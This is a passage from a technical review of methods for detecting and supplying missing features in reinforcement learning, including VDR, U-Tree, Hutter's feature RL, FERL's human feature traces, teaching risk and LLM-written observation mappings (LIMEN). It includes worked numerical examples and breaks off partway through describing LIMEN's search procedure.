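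VDR estimates a policy's value by simulating episodes, called rollouts, on the tree. Each rollout starts at the root, chooses actions according to the policy, and samples each outcome in proportion to its recorded count. The records may not contain every possible outcome, so VDR adds a pseudo-count, one imaginary observation of an unseen outcome, to each action at each node. The first right turn has two real counts, so a rollout that takes it reaches an unseen outcome with probability 1/3. The probability is 1/2 for an action with one real count and 1/101 for an action with 100.

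When a rollout leaves the record, or the policy picks an action that the agent never tried from that node, VDR stops simulating and adds a Monte Carlo estimate of the remaining reward. This estimate, Q(o, a), is the average of all the returns that followed action a after observation o, anywhere in the records. The value of the policy is the average, over all rollouts, of

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(d−1)r_d + γ^d Q(o, a)

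where d is the number of steps the rollout completed on the record.

With only two episodes, the result is rough. Without discounting, always turning right from s1 earns 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.9, but the tree's estimate is 1.05. The error comes from the leaf estimate. Wherever a rollout leaves the record, VDR uses 0.76, the average return over the five right turns in the records, but turning right at the second step actually returns only 0.2.

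More data reduces this error because fewer rollouts leave the record. But in long episodes, the agent has visited most of the deeper nodes only once, and a rollout that reaches them continues for just one more recorded step on average. VDR therefore follows exact histories where experience is plentiful and relies on averages over aliased states elsewhere. Those averages also reflect the agent's past policies, which may differ from the one being evaluated.

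When VDR chooses a policy for the next episode, it adds a bonus to the leaf estimates so that the agent explores actions it has rarely tried:

Q(o, a) + r_max/(1 − γ) × √(log n(o)/n(o, a))

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, n(o) is the number of times the agent has received the observation, and n(o, a) is the number of times it then took the action. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and 100 visits, the bonus is about 3.0 for an action the agent has tried 50 times and 9.6 for one it has tried 5 times. VDR omits the bonus when it scores splits. A split spreads the same visits over two observations, which increases the bonus and could make a useless split look valuable.

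Any method that learns from simulated episodes can search for the best policy on the tree. Keramati and Brunskill's example is REINFORCE, which adjusts the probability of each action according to the return that followed it.

### Proposing a split

To propose a split, VDR assumes that an observation hides two conditions with different rewards or consequences. It estimates these rewards and consequences by expectation maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess. EM calculates how probable each condition is at every past occurrence of the observation, uses those probabilities to update the estimates, and repeats until the estimates settle. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of conditions for each episode, and VDR relabels its records to match.

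In the maze, one possible split gives s1 and s2 one label and s3 another. Right turns earned 0.7 or 1.0 in s1 and s2 but −0.5 in s3. After the split, a policy can turn right in s1 and s2 and left in s3, which earns 0.7 − 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.0, a true improvement of 0.1 over always turning right.

Two episodes are too few to show the improvement. In the relabelled tree, the new policy has a value of 0.95 and always turning right has a value of 0.93. Always turning right had a value of 1.05 in the old tree, so the split appears to lower the agent's value, and VDR would not propose it yet.

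EM can also settle on a poor answer that small adjustments don't improve. When Mandel and colleagues used it to model Refraction players, they ran it from ten random starting points and kept the best fit. Keramati and Brunskill acknowledge the problem but don't mention restarts.

The labels have no names, so a designer who receives a proposal has to look at the occurrences on each side of the split and work out what might distinguish them, such as frustration. If an observation covers three groups of states that need different actions, VDR needs at least two splits to separate them.

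### Telling a hidden condition from luck

The labelling step can mistake chance for a missing feature. Suppose a tutoring program's records contain only single, unrelated decisions. Harder problems earned 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, while encouragement earned 2 or 6 equally often. Three explanations fit these records equally well:

| What produced the records | Best average with a perfect sensor | Worth of the sensor |
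|---|---|---|
| Students who would earn 10 on a harder problem would earn 2 with encouragement, and the rest 0 and 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Students who would earn 10 on a harder problem would earn 6 with encouragement, and the rest 0 and 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Every result is luck | 5 | 0 |

Each record shows the result of only one action, so no amount of such data can distinguish the explanations. But EM may still sort the good results from the bad, and the Viterbi algorithm uses the reward at each occurrence when it assigns the label. The relabelled records then make it look as if the program could set a harder problem only when the student was about to succeed. VDR could therefore report a gain of 3 points when there is nothing for a sensor to detect.

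The records are more informative if the hidden condition lasts. If mood persists for a session, a student who earns 0 on a harder problem will earn 6 when the program next offers encouragement, a pattern that luck would not produce. VDR's proposals are therefore most credible when the hidden condition affects several steps. In those cases, an agent with memory can often infer the condition itself, so a designer should check whether memory would be enough before buying a sensor.

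### Scoring the proposed splits

The main text of the VDR paper scores a split by multiplying the change in policy by the gain in value:

score = D_KL(π_old ‖ π_new) × (V_new − V_old)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. It is zero if the policies are identical. To compare the policies, VDR gives the old policy the same action probabilities in both halves of the split observation.

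The paper's appendix also divides by the uncertainty of the new value:

score = D_KL(π_old ‖ π_new) × (average V_new − V_old)/(standard deviation of V_new)

VDR estimates the standard deviation by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of episodes at random from the old ones, allowing repeats, and values the new policy again. The published settings repeat this ten times, with 100 rollouts each. Four invented splits show how the two scores behave:

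| Split | Gain in value | Standard deviation | Divergence | Main-text score | Appendix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Split A has a larger gain than split B but hardly changes what the agent does. Keramati and Brunskill include the divergence because a split can raise the estimated value just by making the estimates of rewards and transitions more accurate. Splitting by time of day could do this in the tutoring example without changing any of the program's choices.

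The gain in value rules out split D, which changes the policy a great deal without improving it, as can happen when two actions are equally good. The main-text score ranks C highest because its gain is as large as A's and its divergence matches B's, but the standard deviation of C's estimated gain is so large that the gain could easily be noise. The appendix score ranks B first.

The paper's text and appendix define the divergence from the old policy to the new one, as above, but its main pseudocode reverses the direction. Suppose that, for frustrated students, the old policy sets a harder problem 90% of the time and the new one does so 1% of the time. The divergence is then 3.8 in the text's direction and 2.2 in the pseudocode's, so the same threshold would be stricter in one version than in the other. The text's version also becomes infinite if the new policy never takes an action that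 the old one sometimes took, so it works only if policies stay slightly random.

Keramati and Brunskill describe the appendix score as a heuristic version of a significance test, but it is probably too lenient. VDR searches for the best policy and evaluates it on the same records, which favours policies that fit chance patterns in the data. Mandel and colleagues guarded against this by learning policies from some time periods and evaluating them on others. VDR also tests many splits at once. If a useless split has a 2.3% chance of showing a gain of more than two standard deviations, ten independent useless splits have about a 21% chance of producing at least one such gain.

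Unlike the two scores, the gain in value measures what a sensor is worth, in the same units as the reward. However, it assumes that the new sensor reproduces VDR's labels perfectly.

### What the proofs cover

Keramati and Brunskill prove that, with unlimited data, VDR does not split an observation space that is already sufficient. They assume the agent has tried every action after every observation, so that the tree's estimates converge on the true value of every policy. If the observations are the states of an MDP, splitting one of them gives two copies with the same rewards and transitions. Each action is equally good in both copies, so choosing different actions in them cannot raise the optimal value.

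A proof sketch extends this result to π*-irrelevant observation spaces, in which all states that produce the same observation share an optimal action. The best policy on such a space already achieves the same return as the best policy for the full state, so the gain from any split is zero, and so is the score.

The proof assumes that the two copies behave identically. The Viterbi labels may not meet this assumption because they depend on the outcomes, and when outcomes are partly random, the labels can separate good luck from bad. The theorem therefore covers a split by a real but irrelevant feature, such as the colour of a student's shirt, but doesn't rule out a false alarm caused by how VDR labels its records.

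Keramati and Brunskill do not prove that VDR finds every split the agent needs. It can stop too early, even with unlimited data and perfect estimates. Suppose a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent receives one observation, chooses 0 or 1, receives a second observation, and chooses again. Neither observation reveals the bit, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if both choices match it.

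| Observations that reveal the bit | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| First only | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.0 |

If only the first observation reveals the bit, the agent gets the first choice right but has to make the same second choice every time, which is right half the time. The same happens in reverse if only the second observation reveals it. Each split alone has zero gain, so VDR scores it zero and never proposes it, although the two together would double the agent's reward.

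The failure depends on VDR's policies having no memory. An agent that could remember the bit from the first observation would need to split only that observation. Testing splits in pairs would also work, but 100 observations make 4,950 pairs, and some problems would need three or more splits at once. A designer who suspects that one hidden condition affects several observations can avoid the failure by installing a sensor that reports the condition at all of them, but VDR would give the designer no reason to do so.

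### Splitting to predict reward

*Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) proposed an earlier method, in which an agent models the world with hidden states and splits a state only when doing so helps it predict future reward. Like VDR, this method can represent a distinction that no current feature expresses, but the agent uses the split to create memory for itself rather than asking a designer for a sensor.

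McCallum's *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (1996) describes his later algorithm, U-Tree, which chooses distinctions from a known list of current features, past features and past actions. U-Tree sorts the agent's experiences with a decision tree whose leaves serve as the agent's states. Below each leaf, it adds provisional branches called a fringe. It then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples, to compare the future rewards in those branches. If the difference is statistically significant, the branches become permanent.

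A fringe can be more than one level deep, which helps U-Tree find features that matter only in combination. Suppose the list for the hidden-bit problem includes the bit, and the agent is still choosing at random. At the second observation, the agent's chance of success is one quarter whether the bit is 0 or 1. It is also one quarter whichever choice the agent made first. But the chance is one half if the first choice matched the bit, and zero if it didn't. A two-level fringe can detect this difference because it can split on both the bit and the first choice.

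McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated driver weaving through traffic on a four-lane highway. The driver's sensors could produce over 2,500 readings, and good driving sometimes required remembering three steps. Distinguishing every sequence of three readings would have taken more than 15 billion states. U-Tree used 143 states, and its policy drove better than one an expert had written by hand in two hours.

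U-Tree has two drawbacks for a designer deciding what to install. It can choose only from readings the agent already receives, and it keeps any distinction that predicts reward, including useless ones such as the time of day in the tutoring example. VDR's score is meant to exclude useless distinctions.

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, replaced U-Tree's local tests with a single cost for the whole representation. A function Φ converts the agent's history into a state, and its cost is a number of bits:

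Cost(Φ) = bits to describe the states, given the actions + bits to describe the rewards, given the states and actions + bits to describe Φ

Finer distinctions make the rewards easier to predict, so the rewards take fewer bits to encode, but the sequence of states takes more. Hutter looks for the function from histories to states that minimizes the total number of bits, which gives states that are close to Markov without unnecessary detail.

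In his worked example, each observation is a fair coin flip that produces 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one. After 1,000 steps, his formulas give these costs:

| What the state contains | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,015 |
| Current observation | 2,036 |
| Current and previous observations | 1,096 |

Including only the current observation scores worse than including nothing, so a search that made one change at a time and accepted only improvements would never start. Hutter's search sometimes accepts a worse function, with a probability that halves for each extra bit. Here the difference is 21 bits, so it would accept that change about once in two million tries. After only 32 steps of experience, the difference is 8.5 bits and the chance is about one in 360. Accepting worse functions can get the search past an obstacle like the one that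 stops VDR, but this becomes less likely as data accumulates.

Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) ran the first experimental test of the approach in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*. Their algorithm outperformed U-Tree and was competitive with MC-AIXI-CTW while using less time and memory. MC-AIXI-CTW averages over all the history trees up to a chosen depth, and Keramati and Brunskill later used it as a baseline for VDR.

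Evidence from Refraction supports VDR's focus on the value of the policy. Mandel and colleagues fitted models with 5 to 20 hidden states to the players' records. Adding states kept improving predictions on held-out data, but the estimated reward of the resulting policies peaked at 10 states and then fell. The larger models captured real patterns in players' behavior that did not help in choosing what to teach next.

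This result counts less against Hutter's method because his criterion measures how well the states predict rewards and one another, not every detail of the observations. He still lists the choice of criterion as an open problem.

### A rule for adding actions

A designer may also have given the agent too few actions. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose the state for which a person should create a new action, such as another hint in an educational game. Their method, Expected Local Improvement, gives each state a score:

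score(s) = (V_max(s) − V(s))/(n + 2)

V_max(s) is an optimistic estimate of what the state could be worth with a new action, V(s) is an optimistic estimate of what it is worth now, and n is the number of actions it already has. The factor 1/(n + 2) is an estimate of the chance that one more action will be an improvement. A state with one action, a current value of 4 and a potential value of 10 scores (10 − 4)/(1 + 2) = 2. A state with four actions, a current value of 1 and the same potential value scores (10 − 1)/(4 + 2) = 1.5, so the person should add an action to the first state.

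An optimistic estimate of the current value delays requests for states where the agent has barely tried its existing actions. Dividing by the standard deviation serves a similar purpose in VDR by lowering the score of a split when the agent has too little experience to judge it.

Mandel and colleagues considered choosing the addition that would most improve the agent's overall performance, which is close to VDR's approach. They rejected this because it would overlook an action that leads to new states but improves performance only after someone adds further actions there. Their local score avoids this problem by measuring how much each state could improve, even if the agent can't yet benefit. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never permanently neglects a state that has room for improvement, whereas VDR has no comparable guarantee.

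A similar rule would solve the hidden-bit problem. VDR could value a split at the second observation by assuming that the agent's first choice was correct. Under that assumption, the split would raise the success rate from 0.5 to 1.0, so VDR would propose it even though it brings no immediate benefit. Once the designer had made that split, splitting the first observation would have a real gain of 0.5, which VDR's ordinary score could detect.

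The drawback is that some requests would never help. That may be acceptable when a person can write another hint in a few minutes, but a new sensor can be expensive or intrusive. Mandel and colleagues tested their method only with simulated experts, so their results don't show how many unproductive requests a real person would tolerate.

### Later work on the underlying problem

No published follow-up appears to extend VDR or test it further. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2020 preprint of the VDR paper. That year Keramati and Brunskill also published a paper with Namkoong and Yadlowsky on off-policy evaluation under unobserved confounding, where something missing from the records influenced both the recorded decisions and their results.

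Confounding can mislead a designer who uses records of human decisions. Suppose a teacher who could see the students' faces gave harder problems to calm students and encouraged frustrated ones. The records would show a reward of 10 for every harder problem, so an estimator without data on the students' moods would value always setting harder problems at 10 per decision instead of the correct 5. VDR avoids this error because the agent collects its own data and cannot base its actions on something it doesn't observe.

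Newer estimators might also improve on VDR's trajectory tree. *Abstract Reward Processes* (2024) presents a family of off-policy estimators built on state abstraction. The best estimator outperformed existing methods in all twelve cases studied and the median estimator did so in seven, so the results depend on which one a designer chooses. The designer would also still need a separate method to propose the splits.

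## Having a person teach the missing feature

VDR can show a designer where a distinction is missing, but the designer still has to identify and supply it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) proposes FERL, a method in which a person teaches a robot a new feature by moving its arm. FERL adds features to the reward function, not to a policy's inputs, so it relies on a person to object when the robot does something wrong.

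Their running example is a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. Suppose its reward function covers the arm's height above the table and the tilt of the cup, but not the laptop on the table. The robot carries the coffee over the laptop, and someone pushes the arm aside. FERL then works as follows:

1. The robot estimates how well its current features explain the push.
2. If they explain it well enough, the robot adjusts their weights and plans a new path.
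3. If they don't, the robot asks the person for several short movements, called feature traces, that show what it is missing.
4. A neural network learns the feature from the traces.
5. The robot adds the feature to its reward function with a weight of zero, so its behaviour doesn't change yet.
6. The robot uses the original push again, this time to set the new feature's weight, and plans a new path.

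### Deciding whether a feature is missing

The first step needs a model of how people behave. FERL uses the noisily rational choice model, in which people usually choose better trajectories but sometimes make mistakes:

P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β R_θ(τ)) / ∫ exp(β R_θ(τ′)) dτ′

Here τ is the trajectory the person chooses, θ is the set of feature weights, R_θ(τ) is the trajectory's total reward under those weights, and the integral runs over all possible trajectories. The parameter β controls how closely choices follow reward. If a person has two options whose rewards differ by 1, the model predicts that they choose the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 5.

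Reward-learning methods typically fix β in advance. FERL estimates it and treats it as the robot's confidence in its features. A low estimate means the person's behaviour looks almost random under every reward the robot can express, so the robot probably lacks a feature.

The journal version of the work, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, gives the estimate for a push:

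β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖a_H‖² − ‖a_H*‖²)

The person's push is a_H, and a_H* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows. Suppose the robot knows only its height above the table, and the person pushes with 5 units of force sideways and 1 unit down. The squared size of this push is 26. A push of 1 unit straight down would have changed the height just as much, so the difference in squared size is 25, and the robot's confidence, β̂, is proportional to 1/25. If the person instead pushes 5 units down and 1 unit sideways, the difference is only 1 and β̂ is 25 times higher. The robot asks for feature traces when β̂ falls below a preset threshold.

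One threshold may not suit everyone. In this example, pushing twice as hard in the same direction multiplies the difference by four and cuts β̂ to a quarter of its value, so a forceful person would trigger more requests than a gentle one with the same objection.

A low β̂ may also come from human error. In the choice model, β describes how reliably a person acts on their preferences, and a clumsy push can look like a push about an unknown feature. If someone means to press the arm down but slips sideways, the robot may ask them to teach a feature that doesn't exist. Waiting for several unexplained pushes in similar directions would reduce these false alarms, but if a feature really is missing, the robot would repeat its mistake while it waits.

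The check can also fail to detect a missing feature. For example, someone might press the arm down because the cup is blocking their view of a screen. The height feature explains this push perfectly, so the robot learns to stay low everywhere and never asks about the screen. The 2021 experiments measured how well the robot learned features and rewards, but the paper doesn't report how often the confidence check was right.

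### Learning a feature from traces

A feature trace is a path along which a feature steadily weakens. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the robot's gripper above the laptop and moves the gripper away until the distance feels safe. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. To teach the robot to keep the cup upright, they start with the cup upside down and turn it the right way up.

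With traces, people don't have to score individual states. The robot would need many scores to learn anything useful, and people are unreliable at putting exact numbers on their preferences. The person only has to rate a trace if it doesn't run from the feature's highest value to its lowest. For example, one test feature strongly penalises moving over either of two objects and more mildly penalises passing between them. Some traces for this feature start in the gap, so the teacher also rates the start or end from 0 to 10.

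The network computes a feature value φ(s) from the raw state s. Its values imply a probability that one state expresses the feature more strongly than another:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − ½ Σ log [P(s ≻ s′) × P(s′ ≻ s)]

The first sum covers ordered pairs, in which s comes before s′ in the same trace and should therefore have the higher value. The second covers ties, pairs of starting states or pairs of end states from different traces. Without the ties, the network could assign one trace values from 1 down to 0.6 and another values from 0.4 down to 0, and still order the states within each trace correctly.

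If the network gives the earlier state in an ordered pair a value of 0.9 and the later one 0.2, P is 0.67 and the pair adds 0.40 to the loss. If the values are reversed, the pair adds 1.10. A pair labeled as a tie adds 0.75 when the values are 0.9 and 0.2, and a minimum of 0.69 when they are equal. Because P is a probability, an occasional wobble in the person's movement raises the loss a little without making the data unusable.

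A few traces produce many comparisons. The average trace in the 2021 experiments had 39 states, which gives 39 × 38/2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces of that length give 7,410. The ten starting states form 45 pairs of ties and the ten end states form another 45, bringing the total to 7,500 comparisons. The 2022 paper gives the average length as 31 states for what appears to be the same experiment, in which case ten traces would give 4,650 ordered pairs and 4,740 comparisons.

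The person has taught less than these totals suggest. In a trace of 39 states, the 38 comparisons between neighbours already imply the other 703. Bobu and colleagues point out that ten copies of one trace would teach no more than a single copy, so the teacher has to vary the starting points. The ties make up only about 1% of the comparisons, so they could have little effect on the network's training. Bobu and colleagues therefore add five copies of each tie and multiply the ties' weight in the loss by ten, which raises their share of the total weight to roughly 40%.

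### Using the original push again

Once the network has learned the feature, the robot returns to the push that started the process. It works out how the push would have changed the rest of its path, from τ to τ_H, and updates the feature weights:

θ_new = θ_old − α [Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)]

Φ is the total of each feature along the path, and α is the step size. A positive weight acts as a penalty here. Suppose closeness to the laptop adds up to 6 on the original path and 2 on the corrected one, and α is 0.5. The new feature's weight rises from 0 to 0 − 0.5 × (2 − 6) = 2, so the robot now plans paths that stay farther from the laptop.

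The robot changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, because earlier research found that people correct one feature at a time more easily than several. After a teaching session, the most affected feature is the new one. Without it, the robot would have had to respond to the sideways push by changing the weight on height or tilt, although the person had no complaint about either.

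### Robot experiments with an expert teacher

Bobu and colleagues tested FERL on a real robot arm with seven joints, taught by an expert who knew how the algorithm worked. They compared it with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of the whole task. In this baseline, a neural network learned the reward from the raw state and the known features.

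In each of three tasks, the true reward gave equal weight to two features, and the robot knew only one of them:

| Missing feature | Relevant feature the robot already had |
|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | Height above the table |
| Height above the table | Distance from the laptop |
| Distance from a person, more important in front than at the side | Height above the table |

The robot's features also included the cup's tilt. The true weight on this feature was zero, so each method had to learn to ignore it.

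Bobu and colleagues measured reward error as the mean squared difference between the learned and true rewards over 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. They repeated the test with ten random seeds for each amount of data, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations. FERL had a lower error than inverse reinforcement learning with every amount of data. FERL's error fell consistently as the expert supplied more traces, but the error of inverse reinforcement learning did not fall consistently with more demonstrations and depended heavily on which ones it received.

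To compare behaviour, they trained each method on ten traces or demonstrations and planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. FERL's paths came closer to the best possible score under the true reward. The differences in reward error and behaviour were both statistically significant.

The baseline had some advantages. Its demonstrations averaged 61 states, compared with 39 for a trace, and the researchers chose them to be as informative as possible. But a trace isolates one feature, and it can pass through places that a good demonstration avoids, such as the space directly above the laptop. The experiments therefore give good evidence that traces are a more efficient way to teach a known, well-defined feature. They provide less evidence about someone who has only a vague objection, because the expert knew exactly which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues also accept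 that inverse reinforcement learning might catch up if given more demonstrations. Their study of people new to the method comes later in this report.

### Teaching every feature from scratch

The 2022 paper adds an offline version for a robot that starts with no features. The person teaches each feature separately with traces and then gives a few demonstrations that show how to balance the features. Bobu and colleagues tested it on tasks with one, two and three features. FERL received up to 10 traces per feature plus one, two or three demonstrations, and the baseline received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations.

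With expert teaching, offline FERL had a lower reward error overall. The two methods produced equally good paths when the only feature was height above the table, but FERL's paths were better with two or three features. This supports teaching features separately when a reward combines several of them, since demonstrations alone have to show both which features matter and how much each one matters.

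The advantage disappeared when the robot combined several features taught by novices in a simulator. Errors in one feature may be tolerable when the others are exact, but here every part of the reward was noisy. The comparison also favoured the baseline, which still used an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot should check a new feature before accepting it, by testing whether it can now explain the person's input with more confidence or by showing the person what it has learned.

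### What traces cannot teach

FERL can build a feature only from information the robot already receives. In the experiments, the raw state included the laptop's coordinates. Without a sensor that could locate the laptop, the robot could not have learned to avoid it wherever it stood, however many traces a person provided. The designer therefore still has to choose the sensors, even though they no longer have to anticipate every feature.

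Supplying every available reading is risky because many readings are correlated. A full description of the arm and objects took 97 numbers, including joint angles, positions and orientations. With so few traces, the network often relied on coincidental correlations among these numbers. For example, if the arm happened to be turned the same way whenever it was near the laptop, the network could learn to detect orientation instead of closeness.

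Bobu and colleagues reduced the input to 36 numbers, 27 for positions and 9 for the gripper's orientation. Correlations still noticeably harmed some features, so in the main experiments they trained each feature on either positions or orientation alone. They also tried choosing the group automatically, by training a network on each group with half the traces and keeping the one that better predicted the other half. This method picked the right group in about 85% of experiments, but the learned feature got worse when it picked the wrong one. The network learned only the general shape of the feature for passing over or between two objects when given all 27 position inputs, but it also learned the detail when given only the 9 relevant ones.

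Other features are hard to express as a movement. People may know they want the robot to make them comfortable but not how to move its arm from a very comfortable state to an uncomfortable one. Rules with a sharp boundary are also hard to demonstrate, because the feature doesn't weaken gradually. In the tutoring program, a teacher cannot take a student from frustration to calm on demand. FERL works best when the teacher can place the system in almost any state, as with a robot arm.

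### Measuring the harm from a mismatch

FERL adds a feature only after a person objects. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) study which feature a teacher should add first. Their learner copies a teacher's behaviour but observes different features from the teacher. The teacher can add a feature by pointing something out to a human learner or installing a sensor on a machine.

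They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, w* · φ(s), with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The learner observes Aφ(s), where the matrix A might keep some features and drop the rest. The teaching risk is

ρ(A; w*) = max ⟨w*, v⟩ over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Each v is a difference in features that the learner cannot detect. The teaching risk is the largest change in true reward that an undetectable difference of length 1 can cause. If the learner observes some features exactly and the others not at all, the risk is the square root of the sum of the squared reward weights on the hidden features.

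Suppose the weights on distance from the laptop, distance from a person and height above the table are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. A robot that observes only height has a teaching risk of √(4/9 + 4/9), or about 0.94. Adding a feature for distance from the laptop lowers the risk to 0.67, and also adding one for distance from the person lowers it to 0.

If the learner matches the teacher perfectly on everything it can observe, then

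loss in true reward ≤ ρ × ‖μ_teacher − μ_learner‖

where μ is the expected discounted total of each true feature under a policy. The loss is therefore small if the risk is small or if the two policies differ little in the features that the learner can't observe.

Haug and colleagues illustrate the danger with five cells in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At each step, the learner must move one cell left or right, and it can observe only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells, which averages 0.75 per step in the long run. A learner that goes left and alternates between the first two cells visits the middle just as often, so it appears to match the demonstration, but it averages −0.75.

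If the teacher can't add a feature, a worse demonstration is safer. The teacher can go to the middle and alternate between it and the cell to its right, which averages 0.25. The learner's worst deterministic match alternates between the middle and the cell to its left, which averages −0.25. So perfect demonstrations may be the wrong ones for a learner with missing features.

The teaching risk in this example is 1, the highest possible. If the teacher adds a feature that identifies the rightmost cell, the risk falls only to 0.77, but the learner's actual loss is zero because it can now match the best demonstration only by going right. Haug and colleagues found the same gap in larger simulated grids, where learners often performed well despite a fairly high risk. Like the error bound for DRS, teaching risk limits the possible loss without predicting the actual loss.

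Teaching risk is useful for ranking features. Haug and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly adds the feature that lowers this risk most, then lets the learner train on the teacher's demonstrations. In 100 experiments on 20-by-20 grids with 70 candidate features, it did significantly better than adding features at random. Simulating the learner's training with every candidate gave slightly better results, but took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

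The calculation also requires the teacher to know the true weights and exactly what the learner observes. People who push a robot's arm usually can't write down their reward function, and if they could, they might give it to the robot directly. The risk doesn't depend on which situations occur, so a hidden feature with a large weight raises it even if the feature has the same value under every policy.

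Haug and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain FERL's confidence check. When the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, given a technical assumption about the range of possible behaviour. Sensible human behaviour can therefore look irrational to a robot that lacks a feature.

### Inferring relevance from gameplay

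Traces take deliberate effort, so researchers have also tried to infer what matters from people's ordinary behaviour. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of four people playing six Atari games for about three to six hours per game. They wanted to find which parts of the screen the players relied on, including parts the players remembered or noticed without looking at them directly.

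One network learned to select parts of an encoded game image, and another learned to predict the player's next action from the selection. During training, material from an unrelated moment in the game replaced much of the unselected area, so the selecting network had to keep whatever the prediction needed. A limit on the size of the selection stopped it from keeping everything.

Krauss and Yairi then trained reinforcement learning agents on the selected parts, which averaged 16% of the encoded image. They compared these agents with others that received the whole image, the opposite selection, or an equally small selection based on where players had recently looked. Each score below is an average across the six games, with three training runs per game. The scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the agent with the whole image gets 1.

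| What the agent received | Average relative score |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.00 |
| Parts that predicted human actions | 1.10 |
| The opposite selection | 0.68 |
| Parts where players had looked | 0.52 |

The 10% improvement over the whole image was not statistically significant (p = 0.238), but the advantage over the opposite selection was (p = 0.016). The method therefore seems to find useful parts of the screen, though there is much weaker evidence that hiding the rest helps an agent learn. The strict masking may partly explain the poor result for gaze, and Krauss and Yairi say that other ways of using gaze could work better.

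Unlike FERL, this method selects inputs for the policy. It can show that players rely on a nearby ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, but it cannot add anything that isn't already in the image. It finds what people use, which may differ from what the agent needs. In most of the games, accurately predicting a trained agent's actions required more of the image than predicting a person's.

### Asking about features that demonstrations neglect

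Sometimes the robot has the right feature, but the person's demonstrations don't show how much that feature matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and lets the robot's arm pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care how close the arm gets to the laptop or was too busy with the cup to control the distance.

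Their model gives each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the person paid to it:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Attention and weight affect the demonstrations only through their product. A feature with a weight of 10 and an attention of 0.1 has the same effect as one with a weight of 1 and an attention of 1. If attention is close to zero, the demonstrations contain almost no information about the weight. Low attention could also explain erratic human behaviour, which FERL's single β would attribute to a missing feature.

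The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. A large variation in centimetres can't be compared directly with one in degrees, so Merker and colleagues first simulate policies that either optimise or ignore each feature, to measure how much it normally varies in each case. The robot then calculates which set of features the person most probably neglected. A language model supplies the prior probabilities, so that the robot concentrates on features people are likely to care about. It also helps to keep the list of features short, because ten features already form 1,024 possible sets.

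The robot then names the neglected features in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When it learns the reward, it gives each set of demonstrations more influence over the features the person was paying attention to when giving them.

Merker and colleagues tested the method in a simulated tabletop task and in a user study with a real robot arm. They report that targeted questions recovered the reward significantly better than random questions or more passively collected data. The method assumes that the relevant features are already on the robot's list, so it can correct a neglected feature but not discover a missing one.

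Merker and colleagues describe related work by Peng and colleagues, in which a robot diagnoses why its policy failed and uses counterfactual demonstrations to help people identify the concepts that matter. Two papers from October 2026 have similar aims. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* is about changing a robot's representation through language, and *Asking Smarter Questions* is about choosing which preferences to ask about when a reward is underspecified.

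## Language models that write the observation function

VDR and FERL rely on a person to supply the missing feature. A large language model can instead propose features from a written description of the task. These models are trained on huge amounts of text and code, so they can often name a plausible feature and write the program that computes it.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) presents a system called LIMEN, in which a language model writes an observation mapping and a reward function. The observation mapping is a program that turns a simulator's raw state into the agent's input. LIMEN trains agents on the two programs and sends the results back to the language model, which revises the programs.

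### How LIMEN searches

LIMEN looks for the observation mapping φ and reward function R that

maximise E[F(π)], where π is the policy an agent learns from φ and R

F measures success over whole episodes, such as how often the agent completes the task. People supply F, and the model has to find a step-by-step reward R that helps an agent achieve it. A search works as follows:

1. The model reads a description of the task and of the simulator's state variables, then writes φ and R in Python.
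2. LIMEN checks that both programs run and that their outputs have a valid shape.
3. On some tasks, an agent first trains briefly, and LIMEN drops the candidate if the agent almost never succeeds.
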